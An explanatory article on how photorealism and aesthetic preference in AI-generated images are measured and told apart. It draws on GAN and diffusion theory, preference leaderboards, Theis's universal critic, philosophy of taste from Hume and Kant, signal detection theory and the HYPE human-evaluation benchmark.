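# Measuring progress in photorealism: how tests of generated images separate technical advance from taste

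## Two questions about a generated image: does it look real, and is it good?

An image generator is a program that makes a picture from a description, usually a short text called a prompt. Since about 2022, the best generators have made pictures that approach photographs in quality. One measure of their progress is photorealism, the degree to which a generated image could pass for a photograph of a stated kind. Another is whether people like the pictures. The two are easy to confuse because a picture can have both qualities and viewers judge both by looking.

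The answers to these two questions can also differ. In *Can You Spot an AI Generated Image?* (January 2026), Furze gave two generators the prompts "photograph of a man" and "photograph of a woman". For the man, Google's Nano Banana Pro returned a grey-bearded worker in a denim shirt and leather apron, smiling as he planes a piece of wood. Midjourney v7 returned staged portraits in a style Furze describes as glossy, overly perfect and obviously artificial.

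Viewers might judge that a plain snapshot of a man at his workbench is a photograph and that a glossy portrait is not, yet like the glossy portrait better. The snapshot would then rank first by realism and last by votes. The viewers would not be contradicting themselves, because they answered two different questions.

The votes in this example are invented. In real votes on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, Nano Banana Pro ranks well above the alpha version of Midjourney v7, so the model with the more natural look is also the more popular one. But the leaderboard ranks models over many prompts, and each vote records only which image won. Voters may prefer Nano Banana Pro's images because they look like photographs or just because they are nicer, and the ranking would be the same either way.

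### How the generators work

The generative adversarial network, or GAN, has a kind of realism test built into its training. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed training two neural networks against each other. The generator, $G$, turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image. The discriminator, $D$, receives an image $x$ that comes either from the training data or from $G$, and outputs the probability that it came from the data. Training adjusts $D$ to label both sorts correctly and adjusts $G$ to make $D$ fail:

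$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The paper compares $G$ to counterfeiters and $D$ to the police. For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$ are the probabilities of the image among real and generated pictures. If an image is three times as probable among the real ones, the best output is 3/4. If the generator matches the data perfectly, the output is 1/2 for every image, and even an ideal discriminator can only guess. Actual networks have limited capacity and come with no guarantee of getting there. The pictures in the 2014 paper were handwritten digits, small faces and tiny colour images.

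Diffusion models have no discriminator. They work by removing noise, and Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that the method could produce high-quality images. During training, the program takes a real image $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\, \epsilon$$

The number $\bar{\alpha}_t$ shrinks as the step $t$ runs from 1 to 1,000, and by the last step the original picture has a weight of less than 1% in the mixture. The network predicts the noise from the noisy image and the step number, and training penalises the squared error. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and runs the steps backwards. At each step it subtracts part of the predicted noise and, except at the end, adds a little fresh noise. *UniCanvas* (2026) says diffusion has become a dominant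 paradigm for generating data.

The 2020 model took no instructions and produced faces, bedrooms or churches, depending on what it had trained on. Models guided by text came soon after. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history of the field, cites a 2021 paper on "text-guided diffusion models" and a 2022 paper on combining diffusion with "deep language understanding", both with "photorealistic" in their titles.

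The text-to-image systems of 2026 use a language model to process the prompt before another component draws the image. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) published the full recipe for one such system in *LLaDA-Image*. A model that handles both text and images processes the prompt, and a small connecting network converts its internal state into input for a diffusion network with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which makes the picture. Companies that sell image generators publish less about how they work. Duke University's *A new top banana* (2026) describes OpenAI's GPT Image 2 as planning where objects go before it draws, but this is an outsider's account.

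Taste influences LLaDA-Image through the choice of its training data. About 98% of the 220 million training samples are real images, but Chen and colleagues first discarded collected images that scored below a threshold on an automatic measure of aesthetics, then those that scored below a threshold for quality. The training set therefore favours attractive pictures, which is one possible reason if the model's output looks a little too good to be a snapshot.

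OpenAI's models lead the public rankings by vote. Arena (2026) is a site where visitors choose between images from competing models. In the Art category of its text-to-image leaderboard for 29 November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst was first and GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst second. Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.7, Grok Imagine Image 2.0 and ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 were also in the top ten. Artificial Analysis, whose overall ranking includes models released up to September, also ranks GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst first, with Google's Nano Banana 2 and Meta's Muse Image in the top seven. On both lists, the highest-placed model that anyone can download is Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, which has only 7 billion parameters. *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana* (Martindale, 2026) reports that the model can produce an image in under 30 seconds on hardware like the RTX 3090, a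 graphics card for home computers.

### Realism, fidelity, preference and prompt-following

Whether an image looks photorealistic depends on the kind of photograph it is compared with. A glossy portrait that fails as a family snapshot might pass as an advertisement, since advertising photographers also pose, light and retouch their subjects. Furze's complaint about the Midjourney portraits is partly about this mismatch. He calls them hardly representative of an average photograph of a real human, and says that staged portraits in this style have flooded websites and advertisements. Participants in an experiment could judge the same portrait fake when it is mixed with phone snapshots and real when it is mixed with magazine covers.

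Fidelity, a broader term than photorealism, is how closely individual generated images resemble real ones, which need not be photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, and a cleanly formed 7 from such a network has high fidelity but is not photorealistic. Fidelity does not measure how varied the images are as a set, so a program that produced the same flawless face a thousand times would have excellent fidelity but be of very little use. Goodfellow and colleagues also warn of "the Helvetica scenario", in which the generator turns too many different random inputs into the same picture.

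Aesthetic preference means which image a person likes better. An experimenter who knows where each image came from can mark a judgement of realism right or wrong, but a judgement of preference has no correct answer. The two judgements can favour different images. *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (2025) uses pictures with motion blur or heavy grain from professional photography platforms, and treats those traits as deliberate choices of style. These pictures are real photographs, but many people would still prefer a sharp, clean generated image.

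Prompt-following, or whether the image shows what the user asked for, is a separate quality. One of Arena's published sample prompts asks for a "hyper-realistic, award-winning" image of a misty morning in a Danish village, with a bicycle in chipped blue paint, a black cat with faint mud splatters, and the look of a particular Nikon camera. A generator could leave out the cat and still return a picture that anyone would take for a photograph, or include every object and return something that looks like a painting. This user wanted both realism and beauty, so anyone who votes between two attempts has to weigh those qualities and prompt-following together. Developers sometimes separate them. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) lists more natural lighting and richer textures as one improvement and more reliable following of editing instructions as another.

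### How people measure them

In a discrimination test, people look at a mix of photographs and generated images and say which are which, and their answers are scored against the known sources. Set-level metrics compare the statistics of a large batch of generated images with those of a batch of real ones and give a single number for the whole batch. A single-image score rates one picture at a time, while a detector classifies each picture as real or generated. In a preference vote, people choose which of two images they like better, and a leaderboard ranks models using thousands of these votes.

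The choice of method limits which questions can be answered. The best-known set-level metric, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), measures the distance between a set of generated images and a set of real ones, where lower is better. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) points out that FID's design suits collections of images, not individual ones. FID therefore cannot show which of the two portraits looks more like a photograph.

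A score on a discrimination test should be compared with chance level, the score that guessing would give. This is 50% when half the images are real, which corresponds to the output of 1/2 from the ideal discriminator in a GAN. With other mixtures, giving the same answer for every image can score well above 50%. For example, the LLaDA-Image report includes a "reader challenge" in which readers try to pick out any real photographs from a grid of pictures. There are none, as readers learn on the next page, so someone who labels every picture as generated gets full marks without looking at them. Chen and colleagues describe the exercise as a demonstration, not a controlled study.

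Chance also affects scores on short quizzes. On a ten-picture quiz, a person flipping a coin gets five right on average and all ten right about once in a thousand attempts. A viewer who is right 80% of the time on each picture gets all ten right about once in nine attempts. So having few perfect scores is weak evidence that people cannot tell real pictures from generated ones.

Metrics that compare generated images with real ones depend on the reference set, the collection of real images used in the comparison. Ho and colleagues reported an FID of 3.17 for one of their models when they compared its output with its training images, as was standard practice, and 5.24 when they compared it with a separate test set. The model was the same in both cases, so an FID means little unless the reader knows the reference set. In discrimination tests, the reference set is the photographs the experimenter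 chose to mix in.

### Why people measure realism

Researchers measure realism to track what generators can do. They need typical output for this, because a generator that makes one convincing picture in a hundred is very different from one that does so every time. As early as 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues stated that the samples they printed were random draws, not cherry-picked.

People who worry about deception need a different sample. A forger can generate fifty pictures and keep the best, so the sample should contain the most convincing images that a motivated person can get. A dull snapshot may be more convincing than a striking portrait. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people create 4 billion images a week with its tools. Labels that record where an image came from help only in part. Content Credentials, a standard that attaches a signed history to a file, depends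 on developers adopting it, and Furze found that Midjourney had not. After he cropped a Nano Banana image and saved it as a new file, Google's own checker no longer detected the invisible watermark. Where labels fail, viewers must rely on their eyes or on a detector, so it is important to know how well each works.

Companies and their customers also want to compare models, and they often treat the two questions as one. In 2024 Hugging Face's *Launching the Artificial Analysis Text to Image Leaderboard & Arena* observed that generators had reached near-photographic quality, then ranked them based on more than 45,000 human preferences. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) presents a new model by its place in the votes and reports a larger gain in text rendering (legible writing inside the picture) than overall. Legible writing is useful to the people who vote, but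 it contributes only a little to making a portrait look like a photograph.

Arena has a category for "Photorealistic & Cinematic Imagery", which accounts for roughly 43% of its prompts. The name describes what users asked for, and the method is the same as on the main leaderboard, with votes filtered by type of prompt. A glossy portrait that nobody mistakes for a photograph can therefore still win there.

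## The theoretical case for treating realism and taste differently

Photorealism depends on the kind of photograph used for comparison. *What makes an image realistic?* (Theis, 2024) therefore defines realism relative to a probability distribution $P$ over real images of a stated kind, such as holiday snapshots. An image is realistic if it is a plausible sample from $P$, meaning that it appears to have come about in the same way as the real ones. A scan of a handwritten digit is realistic if $P$ covers handwritten digits, but not if it covers natural photographs.

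An earlier paper by Zhu, Krähenbühl and colleagues (2015), *Learning a Discriminative Model for the Perception of Realism in Composite Images*, similarly called a realistic image "a likely sample from our visual world". The word "likely" is a problem, because Theis wants a function that gives realistic images low scores and unrealistic images high scores, and an image's probability is a bad choice for that function.

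### Why a probable image can look wrong

Theis's example is a computer program that simulates coin tosses. Suppose each toss gives a 1 with probability 0.51 and otherwise a 0, and the program prints 1,000 results. The most probable single output is 1,000 ones, because a one is more probable than a zero at every position. Anyone who saw that output would suspect a bug. A working program prints between 480 and 540 ones about 95% of the time. Each sequence in that range is less probable than the sequence of all ones, but there are vastly more of them.

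A program that searches for the most probable image could also end up with a blank one, because distributions of natural images generally give a high probability to a picture of one flat colour.

Counting the ones would expose the bug, but it would miss a program that printed 0101...01, which has an unremarkable number of ones. A tester could add checks for alternation and other patterns, but couldn't keep adding them indefinitely. With a nearly fair coin, every particular sequence has a probability close to $2^{-1000}$, so a tester who checked for each possible sequence would reject everything the program printed.

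Information theorists use a more careful criterion, weak typicality. A sequence is typical if $-\log P(x)$ is close to the entropy of $P$, which is the average of $-\log P(x)$ over samples from $P$. Nearly all long, genuine samples pass, but so do many fakes. With a fair coin, every sequence of ten tosses has a probability of 1 in 1,024, so 0000000000 is exactly as typical as 1100010100. Theis also gives an example with images. If $P$ is pure random noise, typicality constrains only the overall strength of the pixel values, so changing a picture's contrast can make it typical, whatever it shows.

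Theis thinks both criteria measure the wrong thing. They give the probability of the image assuming it came from $P$, but the viewer wants to know whether it came from $P$, which depends on where else it might have come from. The row of ones is suspicious because a simple alternative source, a stuck program, would print it every time.

### Divergences and the universal critic

One way to account for the rival is to compare $P$ with $Q$, the distribution of the generator's images. A divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. If it is zero, the distributions are identical and, as with a perfect GAN, even an ideal judge can only guess which distribution an image came from. Training a GAN approximately minimises a divergence, and FID is a practical measure based on one.

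Like FID, a divergence gives no score to an individual image. Hamdi, Wagner and Gündüz (2025), in *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism*, argue that divergences therefore match human vision poorly, because people quickly spot what is wrong with a single picture but miss many properties of a collection. For example, nobody could tell by eye whether a stream of photographs was newly taken or drawn from a very large fixed album, or notice that a set of pictures could be compressed slightly more than photographs usually can. Yet a divergence is above zero in both cases and can be large in the first.

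For single images, Theis proposes a function that he calls a universal critic:

$$U(x) = -\log P(x) - K(x)$$

With logarithms in base 2, the first term is the number of bits an ideal code designed for $P$ would use to record the image. The second, $K(x)$, is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs the image. A high score means that this program is much shorter than the image's code under $P$.

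For 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the first term is 1,000 for every sequence. A program that prints 1,000 ones might take 50 bits, so the sequence of all ones scores about 950. The alternating sequence also scores high because its program is short. An irregular sequence usually has no description much shorter than itself, so it scores about zero. This deals with the problem of the tester who had too many checks, because a pattern counts against a sequence only if the pattern is simple to describe. The formula in effect compares $P$ with every other process a computer could carry out, with more weight on the simpler ones.

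A generator that memorised a large set of training photographs and reproduced them at random would pass the test. A description of that generator would have to include every photograph, so the generator is not a simple alternative to $P$. Theis accepts this result because a viewer shown one of the reproductions would also have no reason to doubt it.

Nobody can compute $K(x)$ in general. A programmer can find a short program that prints an image, but to be sure it is the shortest, they would have to know what every shorter program prints. Some of those programs run forever, and no procedure can identify all of them in advance (the halting problem). The usual workaround is to replace $K(x)$ with the size of a compressed file. Theis cites Serrà and colleagues (2020), who did this with formats such as PNG. Their score was significantly better than probability alone at picking out images that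 did not belong to a model's training data. But a PNG file is often much longer than the shortest program, so this substitute can miss failures that the true critic would detect.

The exact version is still useful in proofs. Hamdi and colleagues show that an image compression scheme can satisfy the universal critic without anyone having to compute that critic. A scheme that satisfies the strictest possible critic also satisfies weaker ones, including a human viewer. The researchers compare this to security proofs that assume an attacker with unlimited computing power.

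Human viewers usually see more than one image but far fewer than all of them. A generator that always returned the same flawless face might fool them once, but they would soon catch on. Theis therefore also defines a critic that scores a batch of $B$ images together. For images from a generator $Q$, its average score per image is at least

$$D_{\text{KL}}[Q \,\|\, P] - \frac{1}{B}\log\frac{1}{\pi_Q}$$

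where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is a standard divergence, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $\log(1/\pi_Q)$ is roughly the number of bits it takes to describe the generator. With a single image, the second term can be so large that a complicated generator escapes notice. As the batch grows, this term shrinks and the score approaches the divergence. The same generator may therefore fool people who see one of its images and fail with people who see a hundred.

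### What the best possible judge would score

For discrimination tests, the most useful divergence is the total variation distance:

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when no image could come from both. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, a paper on restoring damaged images, define the quality of an algorithm's output by the best success rate that any judge could achieve in a real-or-fake test. With equal numbers of real and generated images, that rate is

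$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{TV}}{2}$$

The proof is short, and *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (2019) sets it out for generated text. The judge's best strategy is to answer "generated" for every image that is more probable under $Q$ than under $P$, and "real" for the rest. Let $S$ be the set of images that she calls generated. She goes wrong on real images inside $S$ and on generated images outside it, so her error rate is

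$$\frac{1}{2}P(S) + \frac{1}{2}\bigl(1 - Q(S)\bigr) = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\bigl(Q(S) - P(S)\bigr)$$

Since $S$ contains every image for which $Q$ exceeds $P$, the difference $Q(S) - P(S)$ is the total variation distance.

Suppose a generator is perfect except that 10% of its pictures contain an impossible hand, with fingers that fork or fuse as they never do in $P$. Its TV is 0.10, so even an ideal judge scores only 55%. With 1,000 photographs and 1,000 generated images, she catches all 100 bad hands. The other 1,900 images contain no clue, but 1,000 of them are real and 900 are generated, so she does best to answer "real" every time. That gives her 1,100 correct answers out of 2,000. If she tossed a coin for the 1,900 instead, she would average 52.5%.

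So an average close to chance can hide failures that anyone would notice. The same 55% could also come from a very different fault. Suppose that 60% of a generator's portraits have smooth skin, compared with 50% of the photographs, and that the two sets are otherwise alike. The TV is again 0.10. The best judge calls every smooth portrait generated, and she is right about 60% of the generated images and 50% of the real ones, but no single portrait is recognizable as generated.

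A forger would prefer the generator with the bad hands, because he can throw those pictures out and the rest are perfect. A company that publishes its images unchecked might prefer the one with the smooth skin, because a batch of 20 pictures from the generator with the bad hands has an 88% chance of including at least one impossible hand. Average accuracy is the same for both generators, so to distinguish them an experimenter has to report results for individual images as well as the average.

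Real viewers are not ideal judges, so their scores set only a lower limit on the distance. If viewers' true accuracy is 60%, TV is at least 0.20, but an accuracy of 50% is compatible with any distance. The fixed album is an extreme case, because someone who had memorised it could recognise its pictures and score close to 100% against fresh photographs, while everyone else could only guess. Blau and Michaeli leave open which divergence best matches human perception.

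### Hume's judges and Kant's demand

None of these formulas depends on whether anyone likes the image. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether judgements of beauty can similarly be right or wrong.

Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) first sets out the case that taste cannot be wrong. On this view, an opinion refers to something beyond itself, so if a thousand people hold different opinions about the same matter, only one can be true. A thousand different feelings about the same object are all correct, because a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself. Hume then points out that people don't consistently accept this. If someone ranked John Ogilby, a minor poet, as Milton's equal, readers would find it as absurd as the claim that a molehill is as high as the mountain of Tenerife.

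Hume argues that the standard of taste is the joint verdict of good critics, wherever they can be found. These critics have good sense, delicate perception and practice, they have compared many works, and they are free of prejudice.

Hume illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste the wine from a barrel. One says it is good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other says it is good apart from a slight taste of iron. People laugh at both until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. The key proves that the men had detected something real, as a sharp-eyed viewer might detect a malformed ear in a generated portrait. But the story is better evidence for skill at discrimination than for correct taste, because finding the key does not prove that a hint of iron makes wine worse.

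Critics have often called Hume's standard circular, because if people identify the true judges by their liking for good works, they cannot then use the judges to find out which works are good. Hume partly answers this by saying that whether a person has the required qualities is a question "of fact, not of sentiment". An investigator could find out whether someone has practised, or stands to gain from the verdict, without first deciding which works are good. Hume also allows for differences in which neither side is at fault. A reader may like Ovid best at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and he says that no standard can decide between such preferences.

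Kant, in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), separates liking something from calling it beautiful. A man who says Canary wine is pleasant will accept the correction that it is pleasant to him. But Kant thinks it would be laughable to call a house or a poem "beautiful for me", because someone who calls it beautiful demands that others agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* explains that this demand means others ought to agree, whether or not they will.

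Kant also denies that anyone can enforce this demand. The validity of a judgement of taste does not rest on "a collection of votes", and no rule of criticism can prove that a poem is beautiful. If a hundred people praise a poem that a reader dislikes, he may begin to wonder whether he has read enough poetry, but their praise does not prove him wrong. A young poet convinced that his poem is beautiful gives up that belief only later, when practice has sharpened his own judgement.

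Kant tries to explain why others should agree with a judgment of beauty that nobody can prove to them. He argues that the pleasure of beauty comes from a "free play" between imagination and understanding. Everyone uses these two capacities to know ordinary objects, so everyone should be able to share the pleasure. The main objection is a dilemma. If free play occurs whenever people perceive something, every object should seem beautiful. If it requires more than ordinary perception, the fact that people share ordinary perception does not show that they ought to share the pleasure.

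In a vote between images, Hume would allow that a panel of experienced photographers could in principle correct a crowd of casual voters. Kant would say the panel could give the voters a reason to look again but could not prove them wrong. Both philosophers were troubled by the tension between the idea that taste is personal and the idea that some tastes are better. Some recent experiments have cast doubt on whether ordinary people feel this tension, but *The problem of taste to the experimental test* (Contesi, Terrone and colleagues, 2024) argues that the results support its existence.

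### Can both sides of a disagreement be right?

Recent philosophers often start with examples about food. In *The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement*, Bob says aubergines are tasty and Margaret says they are not. They seem to disagree, yet neither seems to have made an error. Kölbel's *Faultless disagreement* gives the standard definition of such cases: one person believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake.

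There is a simple argument that two people cannot disagree without one of them being mistaken. If Bob believes that aubergines are tasty and Margaret believes that they are not, one of them must believe something false. Wright, who has defended the idea of faultless disagreement, writes that most theorists have come to reject it as incoherent.

Anyone who explains how Bob and Margaret can seem to disagree without either being wrong has to give something up. Contextualists take Bob to mean that aubergines are tasty to him. Both speakers are then right, but it is hard to see what they disagree about, since Margaret never said that Bob disliked aubergines. Relativists keep the disagreement and let the truth of the sentence depend on who is judging. *Taste fragmentalism* (2025) proposes that reality includes both the fact that rhubarb is tasty and the fact that it is distasteful, although no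 single person has access to both.

Other philosophers accept that disagreements about taste appear faultless and still think there is a truth about taste. Schafer (2011), in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism*, argues that the two are compatible. Hu (2020), in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, holds that in some cases one side has a false belief but is not at fault, because both sides formed their beliefs as they should. This can happen in a discrimination test, where a viewer who calls a flawless fake a photograph is mistaken but not at fault, because nobody could have told from the picture. The experimenter's records still show that she is mistaken, but there are no similar records of whether aubergines taste good.

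Disagreement alone does not show that a question is subjective. *Is Beauty Subjective* (2025), from the philosophy-education organisation PLATO, gives the example of Planet Nine, a possible planet at the edge of the solar system. Astronomers disagree about whether it exists, but nobody concludes that its existence is subjective. People who argue about art also behave as if there were something to discover. *Disputing Taste* points out that their disputes are about objects and can go on at length, with people offering reasons and taking them back. Kaiser and Rudin (2021) found that the impression that nobody is at fault in a disagreement depends on who is speaking and on the participants' own attitudes to the subject, as well as on the words.

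### How a preference could be mistaken

Some mistakes are possible on any theory. A voter may click on the wrong image. She may vote for a portrait before she notices that one hand has six fingers, or admire a picture of a rescue because she wrongly believes the rescue took place. In each case she would probably change her vote if she knew more, and would agree that the first vote was a mistake.

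It is harder to say how a voter's preference could be mistaken if she has looked carefully and knows all the relevant facts. It could be mistaken only if there were a standard for the picture's worth that didn't depend on her feelings about it. She may be appealing to such a standard if she says "this one is better", but not if she says "I like this one better".

Hume gives a good reason to take the standard of taste seriously. He describes a florid, superficial beauty that pleases at first but soon palls, and recommends looking at a work more than once and in different lights. A glossy portrait may delight someone who has seen few generated images, but that person may be tired of the style after the hundredth. An experienced viewer may see from the start what the newcomer will come to dislike. If so, the experienced viewer's taste is better in a sense that the newcomer would eventually accept,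 and a quick vote is weak evidence of which picture is better.

Even if Hume is right about all of this, his standard is still the joint verdict of the good judges, so nobody can write down the correct answers before the judges have looked, whereas an experimenter can do so in a discrimination test. This difference holds whichever theory of taste is true.

### Objections to the contrast

A poll can accurately measure what people like, but it does not test whether their preferences are correct. Suppose that 100 people compare a glossy portrait with a plain snapshot and 70 prefer the portrait. A careless pollster could get that figure wrong, but even an accurate figure does not show that the other 30 people made an error. By contrast, if 70 of the same people say that the portrait is a photograph, and a generator made it, those 70 are wrong.

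The choice of $P$ is a more serious difficulty, because it is a judgement and can change the result. A researcher who takes all the real photographs from a site for prize-winning pictures has made taste part of a test of realism. Still, she can state her choice, and other researchers can keep it fixed when they test a new generator, or replace it to see whether the result changes. She doesn't need a formula for $P$, since a reference set is enough to run the test.

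Someone could also fix a standard of taste by defining the better image as the one that a named panel of photographers would choose. People could then be wrong about which image is better by that standard. But the definition only settles whose reactions count, and a viewer who prefers the other image has no reason to change her mind unless she already trusts the panel. By contrast, once a researcher has fixed $P$ and drawn her photographs, she can establish which images are real without anyone's reaction.

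Viewers also differ in what looks real to them. One person may take studio lighting as a sign of a professional photographer and another as a sign of a generator. In Kant's example, a man who sees a wood in the distance where everyone else sees a town is right to doubt his eyesight, because what many people have seen can be good evidence of what is there. But according to Kant, what has pleased many people can never settle the man's own judgement of beauty. An experimenter who knows which images are generated does not need the majority, and can mark one viewer correct even if the other nine take a generated portrait for a photograph.

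An image's source is different from how realistic it looks, and Zhu and colleagues studied how the two are related. They made composites by replacing an object in one photograph with a similarly shaped object from another, then trained a network to tell composites from untouched photographs, without using human ratings of realism. They tested the network on 719 images that three observers had labelled realistic or unrealistic, with 180 composites in the realistic group. Given one image from each group, the network would score the realistic one higher 84% of the time, compared with 91% for human judgements. So a network trained with only the images' sources as labels could predict much of what people see as realistic.

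A viewer who takes one of the 180 convincing composites for a photograph is wrong about its source but may have judged its appearance well, so a single wrong answer reveals little about the viewer. Measuring photorealism therefore requires finding how often many viewers make this mistake across many images.

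## Controlled tests of whether people can tell generated images from photographs

The simplest way to count viewers' mistakes is to show people one image at a time and ask whether it is a photograph or generated. This resembles coming across a profile picture online, with nothing beside it for comparison. The experimenter records how many of the generated images and how many of the photographs people call generated. Both figures are necessary because a suspicious viewer who calls almost everything generated will catch most of the fakes without being able to tell them from photographs.

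In a two-image forced choice, a photograph and a generated image appear side by side, and the viewer has to say which one is generated. Exactly one of them is, so a viewer's general suspicion of images makes no difference. Some viewers may still favour the image on the left, so experimenters randomise the sides.

The drawback of showing images in pairs is that the result depends on which photograph appears beside the generated image. *Detecting Midjourney-Generated Images* (de Winter, Pfeifer and colleagues, 2025) tested 255 engineering students, who had five seconds to look at each pair of cars or buildings. They picked out the generated image 73.3% of the time. They were right 91% of the time when a generated futuristic design appeared beside a photograph of an ordinary one, but only 55% of the time when the futuristic design was in the photograph and the ordinary one was generated. Many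 seem to have assumed that a strange design meant the image was generated.

Experimenters can also limit how long people see an image. With unlimited time, a viewer can search for a malformed ear or an extra tooth, but in a fifth of a second she gets little more than an overall impression. Some experiments use the same limit for everyone, while others adjust it to find the shortest exposure at which each viewer still answers reliably.

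### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory separates how well a viewer can tell the images apart from how willing she is to answer "generated". It assumes that every image gives her some impression of artificiality. The strength of that impression follows one bell curve for photographs and another, of the same width, for generated images. She answers "generated" whenever the impression is stronger than some cut-off.

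Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The position of the cut-off determines her response bias. Two viewers with the same sensitivity can give very different answers:

| | Generated images called generated | Photographs called generated | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer A | 80% | 60% | 60% | 0.59 |
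| Viewer B | 40% | 20% | 60% | 0.59 |

The formula is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the proportion of generated images that the viewer calls generated (the hit rate), $F$ is the proportion of photographs that she calls generated (the false-alarm rate), and $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For viewer A, $z(0.80) = 0.84$ and $z(0.60) = 0.25$, so d′ is 0.59. For viewer B, $z(0.40) = -0.25$ and $z(0.20) = -0.84$, and the difference is again 0.59.

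Viewers A and B are equally good at telling generated images from photographs, but A needs less evidence to call an image fake. A therefore spots twice as many fakes as B and also rejects three times as many genuine photographs. Reporting only the first figure in a headline would be accurate, but it would make A seem the better judge.

Accuracy is a better summary than the hit rate, but bias affects it too, so a score near chance can result from a viewer's caution as well as from convincing images. Suppose a third viewer has the same d′ of 0.59 but answers "generated" only when she is almost certain. If she gives that answer for 1% of the photographs, she will give it for about 4% of the generated images, and her accuracy will be just under 52%. If her cut-off were halfway between the curves, she would score 62%.

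A viewer with a d′ of 0.59 would be right about 66% of the time in a two-image test, because she can compare two images instead of judging one. Percentages from one-image and two-image tests are therefore not directly comparable. The 73.3% that de Winter and colleagues found corresponds to about 67% for an unbiased viewer who sees one image at a time.

### HYPE: an early standard test

In *HYPE* (Human eYe Perceptual Evaluation), Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019) tried to turn such experiments into a standard benchmark for generators. Earlier researchers had often asked people to judge their images, but each team used its own procedure, and small changes in the task could change the results. HYPE standardized the procedure. The researchers hired 930 raters through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and assigned 30 new raters to each run of the test.

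To qualify, raters had to correctly identify at least 65% of 50 photographs and at least 65% of 50 images from several generators, with no time limit. Zhou and colleagues put the chance of qualifying by guessing at one in a thousand. Raters who qualified then earned two cents for each correct answer.

In the main version of the test, each rater judges 50 photographs and 50 generated images, one at a time and without a time limit. Zhou and colleagues told raters that half the images were generated, because raters would otherwise have discovered the proportion and shared it on forums, giving some an advantage. The score is the percentage of all 100 images that raters get wrong, so 50% means they do no better than chance.

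In the timed version, a rater sees a countdown, then an image for half a second, then four distorted patterns for 30 milliseconds each, which stop her from examining an afterimage. The next exposure is shorter if she answers correctly and longer if she is wrong, within limits of 100 and 1,000 milliseconds, a procedure called an adaptive staircase. If each step up is three times as long as each step down, the exposure settles where she is right 75% of the time, because three steps down cancel one step up. Zhou and colleagues aimed for that level, but their paper gives the steps as 10 milliseconds up and 30 down, which is the reverse of what is needed if every answer moves the staircase. Each rater works through three blocks of 150 images, and her score is the average of the most frequent exposure time in each block.

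Zhou and colleagues used both versions on four GANs that had learned from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, at a size of 64 by 64 pixels:

| Generator | Overall error | Generated faces taken for real | Photographs taken for generated | Exposure needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | 50.7% | 62.2% | 39.3% | 439 ms |
| ProGAN | 40.3% | 46.2% | 34.4% | 364 ms |
| BEGAN | 10.0% | 6.2% | 13.8% | about 100 ms |
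| WGAN-GP | 3.8% | 1.7% | 5.9% | about 100 ms |

The timed test could not separate the two weakest generators, because raters recognized their faces as generated even at the shortest exposure a web browser could reliably display. Measuring the error rate did separate them, and it cost about $60 per generator instead of $360 and took each rater ten minutes instead of an hour.

Raters could not tell StyleGAN's faces from photographs. They judged 60.7% of the real photographs to be real, and 62.2% of StyleGAN's faces, so their d′ was about −0.04. The figure in StyleGAN's row is above 50% because raters leaned towards answering "real", not because its faces were more convincing than photographs.

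This was a striking result for 2019, but the images were only 64 by 64 pixels. Images that small cannot show pores or single hairs, so viewers lose details that could expose a generated face or confirm a real one. On faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, people's error rate for StyleGAN was only 27.6%. However, the larger photographs came from a different collection, Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), taken from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of resolution from that of the reference set.

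Generated images can be unconvincing even when they are small. When StyleGAN made pictures of animals and vehicles only 32 pixels wide, raters had an error rate of 23.3%. The subject also made a large difference for another GAN, BigGAN, whose pictures were all 128 pixels wide. Raters were wrong about 20% of the time on its lemons and 2% of the time on its baseball players.

The 27.6% also came from a StyleGAN that used the truncation trick, which keeps the generator's random inputs close to their average and makes the faces cleaner but less varied. Without truncation the error rate was 19.0%, yet that version has the better FID. A rater who sees 50 faces has little chance to notice that a generator rarely produces unusual ones, so a developer can improve a HYPE score by giving up variety.

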